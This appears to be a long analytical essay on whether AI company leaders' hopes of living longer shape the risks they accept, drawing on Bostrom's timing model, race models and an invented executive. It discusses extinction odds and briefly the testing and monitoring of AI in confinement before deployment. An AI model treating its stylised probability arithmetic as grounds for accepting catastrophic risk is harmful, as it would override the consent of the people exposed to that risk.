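# Do hopes of a longer life shape the risks AI developers take? The evidence

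## What the question is and what would count as an answer

Some people who build advanced AI expect it to cure ageing soon enough to benefit themselves. Some critics suspect that this expectation affects how these developers run their companies, because someone who hopes AI will save his own life has a reason to accept dangers that most of the public would refuse. This is a claim about motive, separate from whether AI will lengthen lives or whether developing it quickly is wise.

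The suspicion is appealing because the heads of leading AI companies keep building a technology that they say could go very badly. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told a Washington audience in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of the future with AI going "really, really badly", Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025). Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has put the risk as high as 20%. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, once gave a figure of 2% for human extinction and later would say only that the risk is big enough to take seriously, according to the economics writer Noah Smith in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026). Many people outside the industry learned of such odds only in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic,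 backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios observed in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane or a drug.

Smith asks why people would build something they thought had even a 5% chance of wiping out their own species. One reason he gives is that somebody else will build it if they don't. The other is that it may make them immortal if it doesn't kill them. Smith believes the fear of rivals matters more, but Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, doubts that it is a good reason to press on, as he told Channel 4 News in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

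Some people who quote these percentages mean literal extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Amodei's "really, really badly" is vaguer than either. Lila Ibrahim, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, would say only that the risk was "not zero" and called anything more precise a guess when Royle (2026) interviewed her for *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*. When people inside a laboratory say "10%", they may mean little more than that they are deeply uncertain. That makes the puzzle smaller but doesn't remove it, since a person who has no idea whether a machine is safe also has a reason to hold back.

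### The companies and the people

The question mainly concerns five frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models): OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. According to *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), the founders of the first four aimed from the start to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and Meta adopted that aim later.

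Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were among OpenAI's founders in 2015. Brockman became its president. Sutskever was its chief scientist until 2024, when he left and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company named after the hoped-for AI that would far surpass any human in nearly every field. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. Amodei led research at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Google now owns, and still runs it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google. Mark Zuckerberg founded and runs Meta.

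The puzzle is greater for leaders who think AI is a serious danger, because no hidden motive is needed to explain why someone who thinks the danger is tiny carries on. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Sutskever all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Meta did not sign, as The Decoder noted at the time. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has since warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI, according to *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* in Common Dreams, but Zuckerberg may not share his view.

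### Four things that arguments about motive confuse

*Survival hope* is a person's hope that advanced AI will greatly lengthen his or her own life.

*Concern for existing people* is the wish for AI to save the lives of other people alive today. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei traces some of his urgency to his father's death in 2006 from an illness that became largely curable a few years later. He may also want more years for himself, but the story can be explained without that motive.

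*Legacy motive* is the wish to be remembered for a historic achievement, or to have taken part in one.

The fourth is *talk*, an act that any of the three wishes could prompt, as could a desire for money. A leader who tells an audience that AI will end disease may believe it, or may be recruiting staff, trying to win over a regulator or selling shares.

Two imagined cases show how these wishes differ. If a rival company cures ageing while the leader is still alive, he and the people he wanted to save can live longer, but the rival gets the credit. If his own company finds the cure a year after he dies, he gets his place in history and most of the people he wanted to save will live, but he doesn't live to benefit from it. A leader who cared only about his own survival would not much mind who found the cure, provided it came in time. Real people have a mixture of these wishes, and it is often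 unclear which one a remark expresses. For example, when Musk says that he would like to be alive to see what AI brings, even if it is bad, he may be expressing curiosity rather than a wish for a longer life.

Whether a leader wants a longer life for himself or for everyone also matters morally. Smith grants that most AI founders, including Amodei, care about humanity as a whole and would like everyone to live longer. A leader who takes risks for that reason may still be wrong to gamble with other people's lives, but he is not acting out of the self-interest that critics suspect.

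### What a risk decision is

A risk decision is a choice by an AI developer that changes how much danger other people face. Paying for one's own longevity treatment does not count, and neither does giving an interview.

- **When to release a model.** Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, and some readers of the online forum LessWrong were puzzled, because Amodei had said on a podcast that companies should not race ahead. The LessWrong author rahulxyz (2026) recalls the episode in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*.
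- **How much to spend on safety.** A company divides its money, staff and computing power between making models stronger and studying how they might do harm. Altman's choice to put OpenAI money into a foundation that works on AI risks, which Smith mentions, belongs under this head.
- **Whether to pause.** In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace of development, and Altman and Musk agreed with him in public, as the Hindustan Times reported in *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. The essay was talk. Stopping a training run would be a risk decision, and so would letting it continue.

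A speech is poor evidence of what a company will do. Altman told the United Nations Security Council that same month that companies should not accept excessive risks merely to stay ahead of competitors, according to Rai in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*. rahulxyz complains that the companies still went on releasing stronger models. But Amodei had written that progress would still seem fast under a slower pace, so one more release doesn't show that he was insincere, and rahulxyz goes too far in concluding that the public should ignore whatever the companies say about risk.

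### A ladder of evidence

*Understanding Process Tracing* (David Collier, 2011) describes four tests for judging an explanation of a single event with evidence. Passing a "straw in the wind" test makes the explanation a little more plausible and failing makes it a little less so, but neither result confirms or eliminates it. An explanation must pass a "hoop" test to remain in contention, but passing does not confirm it. Passing a "smoking gun" test strongly confirms the explanation, but failing does not eliminate it. Passing a "doubly decisive" test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest, but social scientists rarely find evidence that does both.

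Survival hope can explain a leader's risk-taking only if he believed, when he made the decision, that AI could cure ageing soon enough to help him. If he thought a cure was a century off, the explanation fails, however much he feared death. If he meets this condition, the evidence for the explanation can still be stronger or weaker. Suppose that a chief executive named Marsh, aged 58, runs a frontier developer.

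1. **A public remark.** Marsh tells a podcast host that people now alive will reach 150 and that she hopes to be one of them. The remark costs her nothing, and her investors may be listening.
2. **A costly personal act.** She pays a large sum for a company to freeze her body after death, and she takes unproven drugs against ageing. She evidently means what she said. But people who have nothing to do with AI do these things too, and nothing yet connects the wish to the way she treats risk at work.
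3. **A contemporaneous private record**, that is, an email, diary entry, minute or message that dates from the decision itself. In the week when her company must choose whether to delay a model, Marsh writes in her diary that she is frightened of dying before the work pays off. She has no audience to impress, and the timing fits. She does not mention the model.
4. **A record that ties the motive to a named decision.** Marsh writes to her co-founder that the safety team wants three more months of tests, that at her age she can't spare them, and that she will overrule the team.
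5. **A change in the motive, then a change in conduct.** Biologists whom Marsh trusts persuade her that no treatment will arrive in time for her. Over the next year she grants the safety team delays of a kind that she had always refused, while her rivals, her revenue and her board stay much as they were.

The ladder puts private records above public remarks because people are more careful about what they say in public. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes Coxon as writing that many executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and voice fear in private. He was writing about fear, so applying his remark to leaders' hopes is an inference. Private records can also mislead, because Marsh may be writing to win over her co-founder or with a future lawsuit in mind.

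A change in conduct ranks highest as evidence because people misread their own reasons, even in a diary. If Marsh learned that she had two years to live and began to hurry, survival hope would explain it, but so would the legacy motive, a wish to finish her life's work. If she gave up hope of a cure and slowed down, the legacy motive would not explain it. Her slowing down would therefore be discriminating evidence, meaning evidence that one explanation predicts and its rival does not. In real cases, unlike this invented one, competitors and revenue usually change within a year too, and those changes could also explain why a developer sped up or slowed down.

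The grade of a piece of evidence depends partly on how unusual it is. Collier illustrates his tests with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a horse trainer dies with a surgical knife on him. If trainers almost never carry such a knife, it proves that he meant to harm the horse; if it is merely unusual, it is a straw in the wind. Likewise, the weight of Marsh's diary entry depends on how often people of 58 write about death in a hard week, which is probably quite often. Several straws in the wind can add up if they are independent, but ten interviews in which a leader repeats one practised line are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

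### Would she have chosen differently?

Marsh's hope can be sincere without affecting her choice. It made a difference only if she would have chosen differently without it, at the same moment and with the same rivals and bank balance. Nobody can test this directly. Researchers can only approximate the test by comparing people in similar positions who differ in the hope, or one person before and after the hope changes.

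Hope may also raise the level of risk a developer will accept. Suppose Marsh would accept up to a 3% chance of disaster without the hope and up to 5% with it. She would release a model she judged to carry a 2% chance and refuse to release one at 8%, with or without the hope. The hope would change her decision only if she put the chance between 3% and 5%, so it could shape her attitude for years while changing at most one decision.

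A harder problem arises when either of two motives would be enough to produce the same decision. Suppose a competitor will launch in a fortnight, and Marsh would release her model for that reason alone. Suppose too that her wish to live would have been enough without a competitor. She would still release the model if either motive were removed. By the simple test, neither made a difference, yet it would be odd to conclude that nothing moved her. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is likely to be common among AI companies, where money, rivalry, ambition and hope all favour speed. In a 2019 addendum, Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with the point that only some rival explanations exclude one another, so proving that competition mattered does not rule out survival hope. The most useful decisions to study are therefore those in which competition and money favoured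 caution, or were weak, and the leader hurried anyway.

Marsh's hope of a longer life might also explain her own choice without explaining what her company did or how much danger the public bore. If she had held back, her board might have replaced her, or a competitor might have released a similar model a month later.

### When the record is silent

A leader is unlikely to write that he endangered strangers in order to live longer. How much should it count if a search finds no such admission?

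In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (2011), the philosopher Christopher Stephens argues that if finding evidence E would support a hypothesis H, then looking for E and failing to find it counts against H. E supports H when it is more probable if H is true than if H is false, that is, when Pr(E|H) > Pr(E|¬H). His argument does not establish how strongly the failure counts against H, and when H attributes an embarrassing motive to someone, it usually counts only weakly.

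Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investigator starts with a 50% probability that survival hope drove a decision. If it did, a search of the company's emails would have a 10% chance of finding a sign of it. If it did not, the search would have a 1% chance of finding a misleading sign. Finding a sign would raise the probability from 50% to about 91%, but finding nothing would lower it only to about 48%. For a motive that executives freely admit, such as fear of a rival, the two chances might be 80% and 10%. Finding nothing would then lower the probability from 50% to about 18%.

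In Stephens's example, snow without bear tracks is normally evidence that no bear has visited a cabin, but not if a friend staying there always covers up the tracks. A leader with a discreditable motive would likewise hide the signs of it. Stephens adds that a lack of evidence means something only if somebody has looked for it, and outsiders have seen little of what AI executives write to one another.

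Concealment explains why evidence might be missing, but it does not provide any. A critic of the industry who treats each silence as a further sign of guilt makes the accusation impossible to refute.

A leader who wanted to live longer would have little reason to hide it, since the wish is no disgrace. If he talks constantly about the future but never mentions his own lifespan, that is fair evidence that he doesn't think about it much. He would hide a willingness to risk other people's safety for more years of his own life, so silence about that is much weaker evidence. Matthew Brewer, drawing on geology, argues in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that missing evidence can be useful even where nobody expected to find any, because it directs researchers to side assumptions that they can test. Here the side assumption is that the leader conceals what would shame him.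 If his diary is frank about greed and vanity but never mentions death, that assumption looks weak, and his silence becomes better evidence that the motive is absent.

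## The view that hope of survival drives risk-taking

Smith's two reasons for building something that may kill you are fear of rivals and hope of immortality. Only the hope of immortality depends on a belief about medicine, and Smith remarked in March 2026 that almost nobody was discussing that motive. He pointed out that rich and powerful men have always looked for ways to escape death. Genghis Khan spent much of his later life searching for a sage who knew the secret, and rich people today put large sums into speculative longevity companies. Smith suggests that superintelligence might finally provide the answer.

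Smith describes the gamble as a selfish person would see it. Without some breakthrough, that person is practically certain to die within a century. If AI brought a 25% chance of death in a decade and a 25% chance of eternal life, someone who did not care about the rest of the world might accept. Smith does not specify the other 50%. If it means an ordinary 40 more years, and "eternal" means 1,400 years, the gambler can expect about 370 more years on average, against 40 for a person who declines. If the good outcome added only 20 years to the ordinary 40, the average would be 37.5, and a selfish person should decline. The view therefore fits a leader who expects AI to defeat ageing much better than one who expects only better cancer drugs.

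### Bostrom's bet

The philosopher Nick Bostrom analyzed this kind of bet in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The paper surprised many of his readers because he had spent much of his career warning that AI might cause human extinction. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The operation may kill the patient, but he will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom counts those deaths as part of the harm of doing nothing.

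His first model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person alive today has about 40 years left: global life expectancy is roughly 73, and the median age is a little over 30. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. People would still die in accidents, but at that rate they would live about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy when

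(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The limits rise if AI also makes life better. If each later year is worth twice as much as a present one, the limit in the 20-year case doubles to about 67%. The limits fall if people value extra years less the more they already have. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. Bostrom uses estimates from health economics to allow for this reluctance. For the simple bet, his middle estimate lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%.

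The suspicion that AI leaders take risks in the hope of living longer is hard to dismiss, because a leader with that hope could agree with the pessimists that the risk is 25%, or even 50%, and still want to go ahead. He need not be careless or ignorant of the danger.

### Objections to the bet

Bostrom writes that the analysis behind these figures does not by itself support any particular policy. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist regardless of the choice made, and leaves future generations for later work. He has told critics that he would not endorse this view all things considered, but that it might be one component of a more plausible mixture of views.

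In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom calls Bostrom's reservation a deniability clause. He says it lets Bostrom disown the conclusion whenever somebody objects, while policymakers may still take the conclusion literally. Haggstrom thinks a scholar is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, particularly if the other half of the analysis may come too late to matter. This is a fair complaint about the likely effect of Bostrom's paper, but it doesn't show an error in the arithmetic.

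Haggstrom's more fundamental objection is about consent, which Bostrom's paper does not discuss. He thinks it is reasonable to ask for the support of a solid majority before anyone builds superintelligence, though not for everyone's agreement, since that would amount to a ban. A heart patient chooses to risk his own life in an operation, but an AI developer would be risking the lives of eight billion people, most of whom have never heard the odds. Haggstrom expects that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years.

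Bostrom does allow for people who care about others. A grandmother might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, but younger people might want an earlier one for their parents. He concludes that these wishes roughly cancel out. Haggstrom answers that this reasoning covers only people already alive, and that he cares about those not yet born.

Bostrom's own formulas can be used to check how much concern for future generations matters. Suppose the initial risk of extinction is 50% and safety work reduces it by 5% of its current level each year. Someone who wanted only to maximise the expected years of life of people now alive would wait about 9 years and launch at a risk of 32%. Someone willing to give up a tenth of those expected years for future generations would wait about 22 years and launch at about 16%. Even modest concern for future generations halves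 the risk a person will accept, so anyone who finds Bostrom's higher figures attractive must care very little about the long-term future.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the x in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model would then justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this monstrous, even though it would leave survivors who could rebuild, whereas a 97% chance of killing everyone probably would not. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing people at random and allowing a technology to develop. The model's arithmetic therefore stands, but Bostrom has conceded that a rise in average life expectancy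 doesn't settle whether anyone should take the risk.

The bet also leaves out the possibility that AI makes life worse than death, since Bostrom gives life after a successful launch a positive value. A selfish person would fear that outcome as much as anyone. Bostrom also assumes that everybody gets the treatment. Poor people have good reason to doubt that, but the head of an AI company does not, so the bet is better for him than for most of the people he would expose to it.

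These moral objections help to identify whom the bet would tempt. A leader who gave much weight to future generations or to consent would turn it down. The paper shows that someone who gave them little weight could rationally accept a large risk in order to live longer. Bostrom doesn't run an AI company, and he offers no evidence that the leaders of AI companies think this way.

### What a year of waiting costs

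A developer can usually wait instead of choosing between now and never. Waiting gives safety researchers more time, but people die in the meantime. Calculations show that most people of working age who hope for a cure don't always have reason to hurry, though critics who suspect leaders of taking risks to save their own lives tend to assume they do.

Take someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and who has a 0.25% chance of dying in the coming year, which is roughly right for a healthy person of about 40 in a rich country. (The example is not Bostrom's.) If his company launches today, he has a 75% chance of reaching the long life. If it waits a year, he must first survive the year and then survive the launch. Waiting is better for him if

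0.9975 × (1 − new risk) > 0.75,

so the new risk must be below about 24.81%. A year of safety work has to reduce the danger by only 0.19 percentage points to be worth his while. At Bostrom's average rate of death, 1 in 40 a year, it would have to reduce the danger by about 1.9 points. Counting the year that he enjoys while he waits, as Bostrom's full formula does, lowers the two figures to about 0.12 and 1.8.

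Bostrom assumes 40 remaining years of life and spreads the risk of death evenly over them, which gives 2.5% a year. The actual risk is low in middle age and much higher later. A man of 40 may well have 40 years left, but his chance of dying in the next year is about a tenth of the model's 2.5%, so he can be much more patient.

Many people also care less about benefits the further off they are. On its own, this impatience favours delay. If a person discounts each future year by 3%, a life of 1,400 years is worth only about as much as 33 years at full value, while the risk of dying at the launch is near enough to keep nearly its full weight. Bostrom finds that impatience favours an early launch only if life afterwards would be much better than life now, because each year of waiting then delays that improvement.

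The table applies his formulas to a starting risk of 25%. It gives the reduction in risk, in percentage points, that makes a one-year wait worthwhile.

| Assumptions about later life | Person with a 0.25% yearly chance of dying | Person with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, equally good | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| No discounting, ten times as good | 0.18 | 1.9 |
| 3% discounting, equally good | none needed | 1.1 |
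| 3% discounting, twice as good | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 3% discounting, ten times as good | 2.2 | 3.9 |

The healthy 40-year-old in the third row should wait even if safety doesn't improve. He has a strong reason not to wait only in the last row, where he is impatient and expects life after superintelligence to be ten times as good as life today. So if a middle-aged leader's hopes make him hurry, he is probably driven more by wanting a better life than by fear of death.

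A similar calculation can be made for concern for everyone now alive. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the population. A year's delay would save more existing people than it loses only if it cut a 25% risk by more than about 0.57 points, three times the 0.19 points that the 40-year-old needs for his own sake. A healthy middle-aged leader therefore has more reason to hurry for humanity's sake than for his own. If he hurries and talks about the people who are dying, his haste is, by this calculation, more consistent with that reason than with a selfish one.

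The reduction needed to justify waiting grows with age. For someone with a 5% chance of dying each year, as people have in their eighties, it is almost 4 percentage points. Bostrom concludes that people who are old or sick should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. If hope of survival affects decisions about risk, we should expect leaders to become more impatient as they age or after a bad diagnosis.

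A simpler model, which Bostrom credits to Binder (2021), shows how much a selfish person's choice of when to launch can differ from that of someone acting for humanity. It compares the risk of launching with the risk that builds up during the wait. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would no longer make up for another year of exposure. If safety work cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year, and humanity otherwise faces a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, someone acting for humanity would wait until the launch risk had fallen to about 1%. A person who cared only about himself would use his own yearly chance of dying instead of humanity's 0.1%. If that chance were 0.25%, he would launch when the risk fell to about 2.3%, and if it were 2.5%, he would launch at about 19%.

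Better safety research can therefore prompt a launch. If researchers found a technique that reduced the risk from 25% to 15%, the last of these people would launch at once. Someone acting for humanity would still think 15% far too high.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom sums up his findings with the advice "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of AGI, then hold it back for a short time before they deploy it widely.

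Bostrom bases this advice on when safety researchers would learn fastest. Before AGI exists, they must work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can probe it in confinement and use it to help with the research. Bostrom supposes that they would make very rapid progress for some weeks or months, and fast progress for about another year. After that the easy problems would be solved, and progress would slow to its old rate and eventually to a crawl. A month of delay just after AGI arrives would therefore improve safety much more than a month of delay today. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts for months or a few years. In some, it is also worth speeding up the earlier research to reach the productive period sooner.

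In another version of the model, the developer does not know how dangerous the system is and tests it repeatedly. A dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a date in advance. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

The scheme depends on guesses about the rate of safety progress, which nobody has measured, but it gives a fairly clear picture of how a leader would behave if he wanted above all to live for centuries and planned carefully for it. He would push research forward quickly. He would also spend heavily on safety from the beginning, because the spending wouldn't shorten his life unless it slowed the work, and because a person who expects 1,400 more years has more to lose in a catastrophe than one who expects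 40. He would look after his health, which is an easy way to improve his chances. Once the system was finished, he would become cautious, just when his competitors were most excited. A leader who underfunded his safety team or skipped a few weeks of useful tests would be risking the long life he was supposed to want. The training pauses of 2026, however, are compatible with hope of survival.

Marsh, the invented chief executive of 58, overruled her safety team because she couldn't spare three months at her age. If her chance of dying is 0.8% a year, it is about 0.2% over three months. If the risk of catastrophe is 25%, the tests would be worth the wait even if they reduced it by only 0.15 percentage points. She was therefore wrong about her own interests, unless she thought the tests almost worthless.

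People who fear death do not usually work out the sums. Marsh might overrule the team because she cannot bear the thought of dying just before the cure, and no table would change her mind. Critics of the industry could fall back on this version of the view, in which fear of death makes people hasty whether or not haste helps them. It is psychologically plausible but much harder to test, because a frightened leader might rush or become extremely cautious, and a critic could explain either by the fear. With the calculating version, it is at least clear which conduct would count against it.

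Neither version explains very well why someone would run an AI company. As Bostrom says, nobody has full control over when superintelligence arrives. If several rivals are close behind, a leader who holds his model back for six months barely delays the cure, and he can take the treatment whoever invents it. He has a selfish reason to compete only if he believes that his company would build superintelligence sooner or more safely than the others.

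### Second-hand testimony

The boldest claims that AI leaders think this way come from Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google and now a prominent critic of the AI race. In The Diary Of A CEO's November 2025 interview, *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!*, he relayed the account of a friend who had talked to many of the most senior people at AI companies. When the friend pressed them on why they were doing this work, they said that digital life would inevitably replace biological life and that this was a good thing. The friend thought they felt they would "die either way", and so preferred to light the fire and see what happened.

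Harris names neither the friend nor any of the executives. The words are the friend's summary, so we can't know whether any executive used the phrase. It could mean that old age will kill them if AI doesn't, which is the first half of the survival argument, or equally that someone else's AI will kill them if their own doesn't, which is an argument about competition. The friend doesn't mention a cure in the summary. The friend says that the executives have, at the core, an emotional desire to meet the most intelligent being they have ever encountered, which is closer to curiosity or religious feeling than to a wish for a longer life.

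Harris introduced the subject of immortality, saying that some of these people believe they could live forever if AI succeeds, because it could reverse ageing and cure every disease. This claim supports the view most directly, but he gives no source for it. He says he has friends at a very senior level in AI laboratories, so he may well have heard such talk. But he attributes the belief to "some of them" and does not connect it with any decision they made.

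He also reported a remark by a co-founder of one of the most powerful companies. Asked what he would do if there were a 20% chance that everyone dies and an 80% chance of utopia, the co-founder reportedly said that he would clearly accelerate. Steven Bartlett, who hosts the podcast, replied that a successful friend had told him almost the same story about the founder of what may be the biggest AI company. The second account adds some support, but both men may have heard versions of a single conversation, and Bartlett admitted that he usually hears such stories secondhand. If genuine, the remark is good evidence that somebody powerful would accept a 20% risk on behalf of everyone else. It is poor evidence of his motive, because "utopia" need not mean a longer life for him.

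All this is weaker evidence than a public remark by a named leader, because nobody can question the speaker or check the context. Its one advantage is that the executives were speaking in private. Harris himself spends far more of the interview on competition. He says leaders believe they must win because a worse person will otherwise control the technology, and that this belief lets them excuse almost any harm they do in the process.

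One first-hand admission comes from a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong. In *Saying the quiet part out loud* (2023), he wants developers to balance caution against recklessness so that AGI arrives "in the last possible moment" that still saves him and the people close to him. He says his own statement confuses him, and he recognises that he would be gambling the whole future of civilisation on his "meagre preferences" about a few lives.

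This candid admission shows that at least one person consciously makes the trade that critics suspect, but nobody can connect a pseudonymous post with a decision at an AI company. Unlike the people the critics describe, the writer wants AGI to come as late as possible, so long as he lives to see it. A leader who shared his attitude would spend the intervening decades on safety. He also cares about the people close to him, so hope for his own survival is not his only motive.

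*Saying the quiet part out loud* also argues that people alive today will probably survive or die together, so their selfish interests mostly agree and the main conflict is between age groups. If that is right, a leader who gambled to extend his own life would be doing roughly what selfish people his age would want, but he would be betraying younger people and everyone not yet born.

### Proposals to make developers less impatient

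Some people who worry about AI propose spending much more on ordinary longevity research. They argue that if developers are rushing because they are afraid of dying, progress against ageing without advanced AI should calm them down. A developer who already expected to live for centuries would have much less to gain from haste and far more to lose from a catastrophe.

This logic is consistent with Bostrom's model. He considers a case in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, without any help from superintelligence. Most people alive could then expect to survive a 50-year delay, and their risk of dying during it would be lower than the risk they now face over a ten-year wait. A firm expectation of the treatment would be enough to make patience sensible, even before the treatment existed.

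Longevity research would need decades, and many developers expect AGI much sooner. Another proposal avoids this problem by using chemicals and cold to preserve a dying person's brain, in the hope that later medicine could restore the person. Nobody has ever revived a preserved human brain, but even a modest chance of success would make it easier to justify waiting for safer AI. Someone who thought preservation had a 25% chance of working would lose only three quarters of the expected benefit by dying before AI was safe. At Bostrom's average rate of death, the safety gain that justifies a year's wait would fall from about 1.9 points to about 1.4.

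The proposals are very weak evidence about developers' motives. Most of their advocates are outsiders, and some work, or plan to work, in longevity or brain preservation and would benefit from the funding. They infer what developers want from what a person in that position might want. One advocate wrote that fear of death was the root of the AI race, but admitted that he was speculating and had no evidence. An advocate of brain preservation rejects this explanation and thinks money and power are likelier motives, because the leading chief executives are middle-aged and have decades left to live.

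It makes sense to find out what developers want before trying to satisfy them. If hope of survival strongly influenced leaders, those who had arranged to have their brains preserved, and believed it would work, should be somewhat more willing to wait than colleagues of the same age who had made no such arrangement.

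## The view that competition and money explain the pace

Smith's other reason for building a dangerous machine is that somebody else will build it anyway. People who hold this view say that a developer who slows down alone makes nobody safer. They argue that its best researchers leave to work on stronger models elsewhere, investors follow them, governments stop asking for its opinion, and a less careful company takes its place. If they are right, a chief executive would hurry just as much whether he expected to die at 85 or hoped to live for centuries.

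Smith gives this reason more weight than immortality. He writes that everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic knows that if they don't build superintelligence, Musk or the Chinese Communist Party will, and that they would rather build it themselves and give it good values. He says most of them privately fear the work and many would like to slow down, but he thinks a voluntary pause is hopeless. He could find only one case of leading researchers slowing a technology by refusing to advance it, a pause in risky virus research in the early 2010s. His evidence about motives is mostly what people in the industry tell him.

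Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had made enough progress on controlling and monitoring AI to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that executives and researchers increasingly want governments and rivals to impose a restraint they feel unable to adopt alone. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said America couldn't pause because the Chinese wouldn't.

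A leader who says "I would slow down if the others did" looks good without having to do anything, so the statement is weak evidence of his motives. His response to an enforceable rule that slowed every company equally would be better evidence. A leader who hurries only because of his rivals should welcome such a rule, while one who is impatient for a cure should dislike it. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. That counts a little against OpenAI's claim to want restraint, but an audit does not itself limit how fast a company develops AI, and a company may resist one simply to avoid the expense.

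### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the mechanism in a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

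Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anybody is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ on average. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if this team wins, which happens one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, the gain equals the cost. That gives

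s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if μ is at least as large as en. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

With μ = 1 and the greatest enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the two teams had an enmity of only 0.5, they would take full precautions. The danger also falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. More surprisingly, the danger rises when the teams know more. If two teams with the greatest enmity could see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to about 67%, because a leader with a close competitor would cut its precautions to stay ahead.

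These percentages come from arbitrary inputs and are not forecasts. The important quantity for the question of motive is e. A leader who would hate to see Musk in charge of superintelligence has a high e, while one who mainly wants a cure for ageing may have a low e.

### A race between two companies

Suppose Marsh, the invented chief executive, has a single competitor, and each company can be careful or rush. The numbers here are illustrative. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if both are careful, 15% if one rushes and 25% if both do. A company that rushes alone wins, and otherwise the two tie. Marsh values winning at 1, a tie at 0.6, losing at 0.2 and a catastrophe at 0.

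If her rival is careful, Marsh can expect 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 from being careful and 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 from rushing. If her rival rushes, she can expect 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 from being careful and 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 from rushing. She does better by rushing in both cases, and so does her rival. They both rush and get 0.45 each, although they would have got 0.57 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the calculation doesn't include Marsh's hopes for her own lifespan.

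Now suppose Marsh mainly wants a cure and expects to get one whoever wins. Losing is then nearly as good for her as winning, so she values losing at 0.9 and a tie at 0.95.

| | Marsh wants to win (losing = 0.2) | Marsh wants a cure (losing = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Rival careful, Marsh careful | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Rival careful, Marsh rushes | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Rival rushes, Marsh careful | 0.17 | 0.77 |
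| Rival rushes, Marsh rushes | 0.45 | 0.71 |

Being careful is now better for her in both cases, so the hope of survival alone can weaken the reason to race. If a tie is always worth the midpoint between winning and losing, being careful becomes the better choice once losing is worth more than about 0.79, meaning an enmity below 0.21. The example leaves out that rushing may bring the cure sooner, but waiting a year does very little harm to a healthy person of Marsh's age.

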